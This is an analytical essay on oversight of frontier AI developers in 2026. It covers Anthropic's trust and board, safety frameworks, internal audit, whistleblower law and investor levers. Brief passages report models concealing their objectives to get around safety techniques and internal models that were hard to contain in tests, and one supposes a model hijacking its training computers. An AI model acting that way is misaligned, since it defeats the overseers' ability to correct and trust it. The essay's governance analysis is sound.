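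The charter also requires Anthropic to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Offering a model to customers through Anthropic's own service would probably not count as a transfer.

The dispute could then go through these steps. The times are rough estimates.

1. The trustees ask for the evidence and object. They have a broad right to information, although the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data. They can take their objection to the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Amodei can lawfully ignore the trustees' advice. This takes a few days.
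2. The directors vote. Four of the seven can order a delay even if Amodei objects. A board that has already made up its mind could do this in a day or two. With one of the trust's seats empty, the vote could split three to three, and under the charter from before the listing Amodei would usually have broken the tie.
3. If its own appointees refuse to order a delay, the trust replaces them. It holds the only Class T share, so no other shareholder has to agree to a removal. Finding replacements is slower. They would have to be qualified, free of conflicts and willing to join a board in the middle of a fight with its chief executive. The trust took more than four months over Kreps's seat when nobody was fighting.
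4. The nominating committee sends a removal or an appointment to the employees. Organising a vote could take days or weeks. If the old director keeps the seat until the count, Amodei could release the model in the meantime.
5. A new majority orders the delay or dismisses Amodei. The founders' three directors cannot block this, and the founders' 50.1% gives them no direct vote on it. But staff could threaten to leave, as they did at OpenAI.
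6. The founders ask shareholders to amend the trust. Delaware requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholder meeting, and a listed company usually needs weeks more to prepare documents and collect votes. This step would come too late to affect the release, but it could decide whether the trust survives the dispute.

The outcome depends mostly on the second step. If the trust has filled all four of its seats and those directors agree with the trustees, they can stop the model's release within days. If they disagree, the trust needs weeks or months, and the model will probably be out first. Acting late would still help, because Anthropic does not publish its models' weights and a new board could withdraw the model from sale, though it could not undo harm that users had already caused.

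The directors the trust appoints may well disagree with the trustees, even if they are honest and careful. The trust cannot instruct them, and they must consider shareholders' finances even on safety questions, where OpenAI's directors are not allowed to. OpenAI's overseers have more direct power over a single model because their committee can halt its release, but Anthropic's trustees have less reason to want a model sold.

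The trustees are not publicly known to have removed a director or opposed a release, so the trust's power remains untested.

### Criticisms of the trust

For three years outsiders complained that nobody could read the trust agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still called the trust opaque on 22 October 2026. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus, as Rijo reports, so this criticism is now largely out of date. It had been serious because, without the agreement, nobody outside could tell how easily shareholders might dissolve the trust, and Anthropic was asking the public to rely on its main safeguard without being able to check it.

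The trust does not have to make its own public filings, so outsiders learn little about what it asks the company or how its members vote. Its most regular public statement may be the closing commentary, about two pages long, in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company writes.

The founders' part in choosing the first trustees is a weaker objection than it used to be, because only one of the four trustees in October 2026, Shah, belonged to the original group. That group also included Paul Christiano, now the OpenAI Foundation's outspoken new director. A company would be unlikely to pick someone like him if it only wanted trustees who would simply approve its decisions. Still, trustees who choose their own successors tend to choose people like themselves, and they hear the chief executive's opinion of each candidate first. Anthropic confirms that existing trustees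 select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic".

Mowshowitz has a different worry about the trustees' backgrounds, and calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, yet none of the four had made a career in it. People who have run a central bank or a large health charity know how to question executives and how institutions fail. But a trustee who cannot judge a model's test results has to rely on someone else's reading of them, and in the release example that person could easily be an Anthropic employee.

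The hardest criticism to answer is that the trust elects directors but does not make company decisions. Bilanz reported that the trust can stop company decisions, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true only if the trust stops decisions through the directors it elects, which is slow and uncertain.

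Anthropic deliberately designed it this way. It argues that accountable directors will strike the right balance "at key junctures", when its decisions have consequences far beyond the company. Morley and colleagues add that the founders think safety and commercial success go together, so they wanted trustees who work closely with the company. These are reasonable arguments for a board that sets direction over several years. They are less convincing for decisions about a dangerous model two weeks from release, which a frontier developer now faces several times a year. Morley and colleagues were also defending their own design, although they call it a "modest experiment".

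It is also unclear who could make the trustees act if they did nothing. The company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but the people the trust exists to protect cannot. The designers' account of Anthropic's trust describes no public official with the role that two attorneys general have at OpenAI.

### Founder control without a trust: Meta, Alphabet and xAI

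Three of Anthropic's main competitors belong to companies in which founders hold most of the votes and no body like Anthropic's trust appoints directors. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Meta develops its own models, and SpaceX owns xAI. The figures below for Meta and Alphabet are approximate and based on the companies' 2025 filings. Those for SpaceX are Adams and Ferreira's 2026 estimates.

| Company | Who controls the general vote | Their share of the stock | Who can elect most directors |
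| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% plus their Class A votes | About 10% | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% | About 13% | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly more than half between them | A little over 10% | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk, with more than 80% | About 42% | Musk |

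On votes and money alone, Anthropic looks a lot like Meta, because the founders own a small part of the stock but win any general vote. Anthropic defends this by calling its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and other founders have used similar arguments. The argument has some merit. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), Amodei was one of the first AI executives to call for slowing AI development. Investors who dislike a costly delay cannot vote him out, and Zuckerberg could hold back a model just as freely. But at both companies, voting control equally protects a founder who wants to move faster.

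Alphabet differs slightly because Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in 2019, so in principle they can check the chief executive, whom their votes could help remove. At Meta and SpaceX, the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, so the board has to supervise the person who elects it.

The trust therefore matters most when Anthropic's founders are wrong, divided or gone. If they are divided, they may fail to agree on a vote and lose control of the other three seats. Once fewer than three founders remain, the trust will be the most powerful single group in the company, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on. The most worrying case is when the founders are united and wrong. They serve as chief executive, president and board chair, have a seat on the nominating committee, and may have the support of most of the staff. To oppose them, the trustees have four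 board seats and the right to refill them.

That is still more than anyone has at Meta or SpaceX. If every other director at Meta voted to block a model, Zuckerberg could use his own votes to elect a new board and release the model anyway. Amodei and his co-founders could replace only three of Anthropic's seven directors.

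## Risk officers, internal auditors and employees

Directors and trustees mostly learn about a dangerous model from the people who built it. A tester notices a problem and tells a manager, and the warning passes through several people before it reaches anyone who can stop a release. Each person in between can soften it or decide it isn't worth passing on.

### How a warning travels at OpenAI

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI finds that an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its safety framework, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two capability thresholds for each area. A model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at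 "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

The researcher's results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more testing. If it has crossed one, the group reads a second report on the planned safeguards and recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. Its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

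The chief executive, or someone they pick, then makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the full board can reverse it. The framework predates the October 2025 agreements that let the committee itself halt a release.

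The advisory group is the weak point, because the chief executive or the delegate appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) identified this problem in an earlier version of the framework, under which the board had to rely on information from groups that the chief executive controlled. If the group decides that the researcher's finding isn't a real risk, it can recommend doing nothing, and the board may never think to ask about it. Under the earlier version, the chief executive at least consulted the board about appointments, but the 2025 text doesn't include this.

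Caputo would model a fix on the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and whose funding doesn't come from Congress. The company's board would ratify appointments to the advisory group, members would be protected from removal, and a separate fund would pay for their work. Caputo concedes that this would slow the company down. The framework includes none of these protections, but it lets any employee ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. Employees can therefore notice when the chief executive has overruled the group.

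#### What changed in the summer of 2026

The Critical threshold had its first real test in August 2026, when OpenAI found early signs that its model Astra might have reached it for cyberattacks. The company was also dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face around that time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, and four days later its *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, but it had not done so. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards when it already needed them. The framework seems to have had some effect, since the company paused expensive work. But the people who wanted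 to release Astra also decided, late in the process, which safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI has since given staff on duty some power to stop a model. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In late June, before the break-in and the new rule, responders had linked suspicious agent activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The rule covers training and testing but not releases, and outsiders don't know whether anyone has used it to interrupt an expensive run.

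Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it and said its leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Neither side disputes that separate teams now handle separate risks, so they disagree mainly about whether these still amount to one team. Splitting the work makes it easier to miss a danger that spans several subjects, such as a model using its hacking skills to take over the computers on which researchers train it.

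### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic rewrites its framework much more often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, the fifth version since February. The original policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. GovAI, a governance research group, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this commitment lasted through version 2.2. Anthropic dropped its unconditional form in the February rewrite. The company now separates its recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, and lists commitments that relate to competitors in an appendix.

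Anthropic relies more on risk reports in place of the old rule, and publishes them every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also covers the company's review of models before internal deployment, meaning use in its own work. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but this review is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

In February Anthropic promised only to "work towards" regular public review of its risk reports by outsiders, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Two months later, according to the company's log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the right to request an outside review of a risk report. The trust must approve the reviewers, and the company has to brief the trustees regularly. Trustees who aren't AI specialists therefore no longer have to depend on an employee's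 reading of the evidence.

Anthropic's framework has also included a Responsible Scaling Officer since 2023. In October 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders. A co-founder is hard to ignore or fire. But each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and halting a release could reduce their value.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* assigns the decision to company governance bodies instead of a named officer. These bodies must find the argument for a model's safety adequate before general release if the model has reached a "critical capability level". The company also extended this kind of review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Insiders make the first decision at all three companies, and Google DeepMind's framework gives nobody outside the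 company a veto.

### Three lines, and the missing third

Banks and many other large organisations divide risk work into "three lines", a model that the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. Managers who run an activity are responsible for its risks. Specialists, such as risk officers, set limits and challenge the managers. Auditors test whether the managers and specialists are doing what they claim, and report to the board. At an AI company, the head of a training run would be responsible for its risks, and a risk officer would question the safety tests. An auditor might pick twenty past releases and check whether anyone had answered the risk officer's objections.

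OpenAI's advisory group resembles a team of risk officers, although it answers to the chief executive. The company's Preparedness Framework mentions auditors only for security controls, such as those on access to computers. No auditor is assigned to check whether the group's warnings reached the board.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose how to fill this gap. Internal audit is a unit that tests whether a company's controls work and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. They describe three levels at which it could work:

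| Level | What auditors examine | How fast the findings go stale | Cost and disruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid and refusals hold up | Fast | High |
| Surrounding systems | Monitoring, access controls, protection of model weights, incident response | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve or override a release, and how warnings reach the board | Slowest | Low |

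At OpenAI, an auditor at the middle level could plant a fake alert and measure how long the teams take to pause the activity. Auditing governance is the cheapest option, but it can't show that the safety tests were any good, because a company could follow its release procedure perfectly and still approve a dangerous model.

Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive on staff who brings in outside specialists. Employees already have secure access to sensitive systems, and the outsiders add expertise and some independence. Auditors' access would depend on the task, since anyone who can read model weights and logs can also leak them. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss about two releases out of three. They suggest combining scheduled audits with quick reviews and continuous checks.

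Nobody has yet tried this design on a frontier developer. Auditors would need scarce AI expertise, and they may find it hard to stay independent in a company run by its founders. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already pushes companies in this direction. Those that sign it must make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management works, though they don't have to create an audit unit.

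### What twelve companies had promised

In December 2025, few companies had given auditors any role in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gives reasons and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores so that others can check them.

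Anthropic came first with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75% because it described the role in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 got 25% for mentioning something similar.

A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54% overall. On governance alone it would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. That gap was the widest of the study's four areas, and it is probably one of the easier ones to close, because other industries have long known how to appoint risk officers and auditors. Measuring the danger of a new model is a harder, partly scientific problem.

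These scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. A zero on internal audit means that the safety framework gives internal auditors no role. The company may still have them, since large listed companies usually do for their accounts. Scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria come from earlier work by Siméon Campos, one of the scorers. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so its score is out of date. Still, some weaknesses are clear from the texts without any scoring. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who could veto a decision.

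### OpenAI's two frameworks

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which remains voluntary.

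| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Dangers | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
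| Model reaches the highest danger level | Halt development until safeguards are specified | Withhold release unless safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level |
| Outside testers | OpenAI will use them if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may" consult them |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers major new AI agents | Covers some risks of models evading oversight |

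The criticism is right about the most important promise: only the voluntary framework commits OpenAI to halting development. That framework also covers internal use more fully. The difference over outside testers is smaller than Not For Private Gain suggests, because the voluntary promise has several escape clauses. The legal framework covers much smaller disasters than the voluntary one and adds manipulation as a danger. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and the newer document as an application of its relevant parts to specific legal duties. That description is fair, but under this arrangement the company can abandon its commitment to halt development without breaching the document that SB 53 enforces.

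OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, goes further than either document. It argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run of a certain type continues. These are early guidelines that the company hopes to turn into a framework.

### Refusal, letters and resignation

When the official channels fail, employees can still refuse to do the work. One engineer's refusal rarely stops a project, because a manager can give the task to someone else, so refusing works better when many employees do it together. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire. Giving in was fairly easy because the demand was specific and the contract was small for a company of Google's size.

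Executives can agree with letters about the pace of AI development, like the open letter of 2026, and still insist that all companies slow down together, because a company that slows down alone loses revenue and may lose its lead. Employees also don't always push for caution, as OpenAI's staff showed when they forced Altman's return in 2023.

Staff have this power because they are hard to replace, and that may not last. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it gives every researcher the equivalent of a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A company with such a model could lose many engineers and continue its work. Staff would then have less power to check the company at the same time as its models became more dangerous.

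A resignation can attract attention, as the researcher Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic did in September 2026. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, left in May 2024 and said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. But someone who leaves loses access to the evidence, usually can't reveal what they saw, and may be replaced by someone less worried. Not For Private Gain cites high turnover among OpenAI's safety staff, including its head of safety systems, as a warning sign. He announced his departure days before the Hugging Face break-in.

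Employees can also influence a company by talking to reporters. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly held models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

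Outsiders can't check the tests or tell how many people "many" refers to, but the report suggests that employees see dangers well before the public does. Six days later, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Worried staff may have contributed to that decision, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

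### What the law protects

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and from enforcing contracts that forbid such reports. These employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. At OpenAI, this lets a researcher reach the board without going through advisers the chief executive has chosen.

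The act protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the servers running and notices strange traffic might not qualify, and a contractor wouldn't. The act doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking, but a lot of risky conduct in AI is legal.

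The contents of OpenAI's legal framework also matter for employees who report misconduct. An employee who reports a breach of the framework is probably reporting a violation of SB 53. One who reports that OpenAI has ignored its voluntary promise to halt development would instead have to show reasonable cause to believe that the company's conduct posed a specific and substantial danger to the public, which is much harder to judge alone and under pressure.

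The EU's whistleblower rules are broader in some ways, because they protect contractors as well as employees and cover going public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. Anthropic's stock-market listing also brings its employees under US protections for people who report securities fraud, which could include a false statement to investors about safety. Anthropic also publishes a policy against retaliation for reporting breaches of its safety framework, although it can change that policy.

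### Contracts, shares and loyalty

Legal protection helps little if speaking up costs someone most of their savings. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, expecting to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report OpenAI dropped the terms and said it would not take back anyone's earned shares.

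The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to give up such agreements. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts. SB 53 has since provided part of this for employees in safety roles.

Ordinary confidentiality terms remain, and they have a legitimate purpose, since a leaked test result could help a rival or teach an attacker how to misuse a model. But they also leave a worried employee unsure which facts are safe to mention, so the cautious choice is to say nothing. Owning shares adds to the pressure to stay quiet, even without any threat. Staff at a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges it, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with management. Anthropic's listing should weaken that incentive once employees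 can sell freely, though anyone who still holds a lot of stock loses money if a safety warning pushes the price down.

Loyalty can also discourage employees from speaking out or leaving. Many joined these companies because they thought a careful developer should be at the frontier, and they may worry that a public complaint would mainly help a less careful competitor. They may also think they can do more good by staying. This is sometimes true, because a safety researcher can fix problems from inside the company that they could only criticize from outside. But employees can make the same argument after every disappointing decision, so anyone who relies on it should decide in advance what would make them leave.

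## Investors: votes, money and the share price

A safety warning that lowers a developer's share price can cost outside investors far more than it costs employees who own stock. Investors also have more ways to respond. In November 2023, OpenAI's investors had no votes, but their pressure helped bring back its dismissed chief executive.

| Lever | Who holds it | Which way it tends to push |
| --- | --- | --- |
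| Electing directors | Holders of voting shares, often mainly the founders | Either way, depending on who controls the vote |
| Contractual vetoes | Early investors, lenders and business partners | Towards protecting their own money |
| Releasing funds in stages | Investors who have promised money but not yet paid it | Speed, if payment depends on growth |
| Supplying computing power | Chip makers and cloud companies | Speed |
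| Selling shares | Any shareholder | Either way, through the share price |
| Shareholder proposals | Usually small investors with a cause | Caution, mostly by asking for reports |
| Suits over misleading disclosure | Investors who lost money | Towards accurate statements, and only indirectly caution |

### Votes, vetoes and promised money

Where each share has one vote, large investors can replace directors who hold back a profitable model as easily as directors they consider reckless. At Anthropic they can do neither, because the trust and the founders together control every board seat.

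Investors in a private company often negotiate a veto over decisions such as selling the company or creating shares that rank ahead of theirs. An investor could in principle ask for a veto over releasing a dangerous model, but that is not a standard term. Most of these vetoes end when the company goes public and its early investors' preferred shares convert into ordinary shares.

Some investors promise money and pay it in stages. The chip company AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Google had offered another $20 billion, subject to conditions. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, citing Amazon's accounts, reports that Amazon had $15 billion left to pay in stages. AMD's condition rewards fast expansion. An investor worried about safety could instead release each payment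 only after an outside evaluator had approved the latest model.

The listing weakened investors' power to withhold money until Anthropic meets their conditions. Google and AMD paid $12.5 billion of the promised money at once, so Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions to get that amount.

### What Anthropic's listing raised

Anthropic had told investors to expect a price of $70 to $78 a share and sold at $83. The public offering raised $93.5 billion, about $2 billion of which went to existing shareholders who sold stock. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to seven technology companies at the same price. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after costs. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put the company's value at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting every share Anthropic might still issue.

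On the first page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic reminded buyers that its directors have a duty, because it is a public benefit corporation, to balance profit against other interests. Buyers therefore can't count on the directors to choose the most profitable option when it conflicts with safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could make some investors discount the stock. The shares sold above the expected range, so any discount was probably small compared with the growth buyers expected.

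Anthropic also described pressure in the other direction. It said its success depended largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. That reading was a little too strong, because a month later the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else.

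### Suppliers that are also owners

Most of the companies in the private sale also earn money from Anthropic's growth in other ways. Amazon did not take part, but it is a large shareholder and a large supplier. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years.

| Company | Bought in the private sale | Other money at stake |
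| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $10 billion | 13.4% of Anthropic in total; up to $10 billion more in conditional financing |
| NVIDIA | $10 billion | Sells chips that Anthropic uses |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Chip sales; up to $2.5 billion more in staged share purchases |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | About $125.2 billion in equipment rent over five years; offers Anthropic loans |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | At least $47.2 billion in payments from Anthropic by June 2033 |
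| Micron | $1 billion | Makes memory for AI chips |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | Part of a group that manufactures AI chips |
| Amazon | None | 14.6% of Anthropic; more than $100 billion in cloud sales |

A computing supplier could stop a developer faster than any shareholder, because frontier models can't be trained or run without computers. But a supplier that did so for safety reasons would lose income. Broadcom's rent from Anthropic is about 125 times what Broadcom paid for its new shares, and it may also lend Anthropic money to pay some of that rent. If Broadcom cut Anthropic off over a dangerous model, it would lose the rent, put any loans at risk and probably send a huge customer to a competitor. Its other customers might also start looking for a backup supplier.

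Amazon has more reason to worry about a disaster, because an accident that ruined Anthropic could wipe out Amazon's stake. The stake was worth about $161 billion at the offering price, more than Anthropic has promised to spend on cloud services. But a long pause could also lower the stake's value, and Amazon's shares carry no general vote.

Google and SpaceX have a different conflict of interest because they build competing models. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power under a deal that runs through 2029. If either company withheld computing power and cited safety, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was protecting the public or its own product.

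Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, including rights over what happens if rent goes unpaid. But Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

#### What a pause costs

Anthropic's contracts make slowing down expensive even if no investor complains. The company has committed roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. Some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Mills adds that missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements and force it to repay debt sooner.

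At that rate, six weeks of payments come to about $8 billion, which Anthropic can afford. By Mowshowitz's count, it had about $131 billion before the listing, and it was bringing in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It can also use the computers to serve customers or do safety research during the delay. A year without a new model would be much harder, because customers could move to competitors while Anthropic still had to make the payments. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the capital already committed to AI will prevent companies from slowing down. That is too strong a claim about a delay of a few weeks, but it may well be right about a long one.

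### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders of a listed American company who meet ownership requirements can put a proposal on the ballot at its annual meeting. The result is usually advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority. In 2026 the number of proposals about AI at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet reached double figures for the first time, even though these companies received fewer proposals overall, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*.

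None of the proposals below passed. For Alphabet, the totals come from TechGraph and the percentages from two entries by the investor network PRI, *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* and one on advertising. Meta's figure comes from *Meta AGM Results*.

| Meeting | What the proposal asked for | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, 2025 | A report on the risks of how it uses data for AI | 12.4% (1.54 billion votes to 10.9 billion) |
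| Alphabet, 2025 | An independent review of AI-driven advertising and human rights | 14.3% (1.78 billion to 10.69 billion) |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Action on discrimination in generative AI | 0.5% (57 million to 12.41 billion) |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on whether it can detect customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | Over 26% |
| Amazon, 2025 | Stronger board oversight of AI-related human rights risks | No majority |
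| Meta, 2026 | A report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Worker input on AI | No majority |

GeekWire reported Amazon's 2025 result, and Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* reported the 2026 result. Alphabet's shareholders also rejected all ten shareholder proposals in June 2026.

#### How much the founders' votes matter

Alphabet's founders hold most of a class of shares with ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) recalculated the June results without that class. Support for giving every share one vote rose from 31% to an estimated 96%. The only other result that changed was the vote on executive pay, so the AI proposals would have failed even without the ten-vote shares.

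The same calculation gives rough figures for 2025. If 96% of the other shareholders' votes again backed equal voting, those shareholders cast about 4 billion votes. If every ten-vote share opposed both the advertising and data proposals, around 45% of the other shareholders' votes supported the first and 39% supported the second. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes. If he cast them all against the data proposal there, at least 26% of the other votes supported it.

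Founder control therefore makes outside concern look much smaller than it is, but most other shareholders also voted no. Microsoft has no controlling founder, and the proposal there still got only about a quarter of the vote. Its shareholders will vote on it again on 8 December 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement supporting the proposal, says the filers now hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, up from $80 million a year earlier, but that is still a tiny part of a company worth trillions.

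Most of these proposals are requests for a report on privacy, discrimination or misuse by customers, and none would let anyone halt a frontier model. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a proposal to make oversight of AI risks a formal duty of the board's audit committee, came closest to a structural change.

Shareholders may soon find it harder to get proposals onto a ballot, because the US securities regulator is moving to end federal oversight of these votes. Microsoft has agreed to preserve its shareholders' right to submit proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*), but other companies may not do the same.

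### Suits over misleading statements

American investors can sue if a company's false or misleading statements led them to pay too much for its shares. If the statement was in the documents for a public offering, they usually don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. This gives a company a strong reason to disclose every danger it can think of. Anthropic's risk factors filled 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

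Some of those pages are informative. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure their alignment. Companies rarely make such direct admissions to outsiders when they are trying to sell them something.

But a company that warns of a danger and goes ahead anyway has a good defence against this kind of suit. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the filing presents the harms as possible costs to Anthropic and doesn't count the costs to everyone else. Damages depend on what investors lost, so a harm that doesn't affect the share price gives them no grounds to sue. The threat of a suit can also discourage openness. Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be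 used against us in litigation", which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague statements.

In June 2026 investors sued Microsoft, alleging that it had exaggerated the success of its AI assistant Copilot and misled them about its partnership with OpenAI (Okemwa, 2026, *Shareholders say Microsoft's AI story doesn't match reality as Azure's growth plateaus*). That suit is about commercial claims, and a similar one over safety would need something like a company falsely stating that outsiders had tested a model, followed by a fall in its share price when the truth came out.

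### Selling shares, and how prices have moved

When investors sell and the share price falls, the company finds it more expensive to raise money, and its founders and staff lose wealth. Anthropic is less exposed to this than most companies, because it has just raised enough to pay its bills for some time. Many sales will also have nothing to do with safety. The venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed each held a stake of about $25 billion after the listing (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Venture funds eventually have to return money to their backers, so they will probably sell whether or not they trust Anthropic's models.

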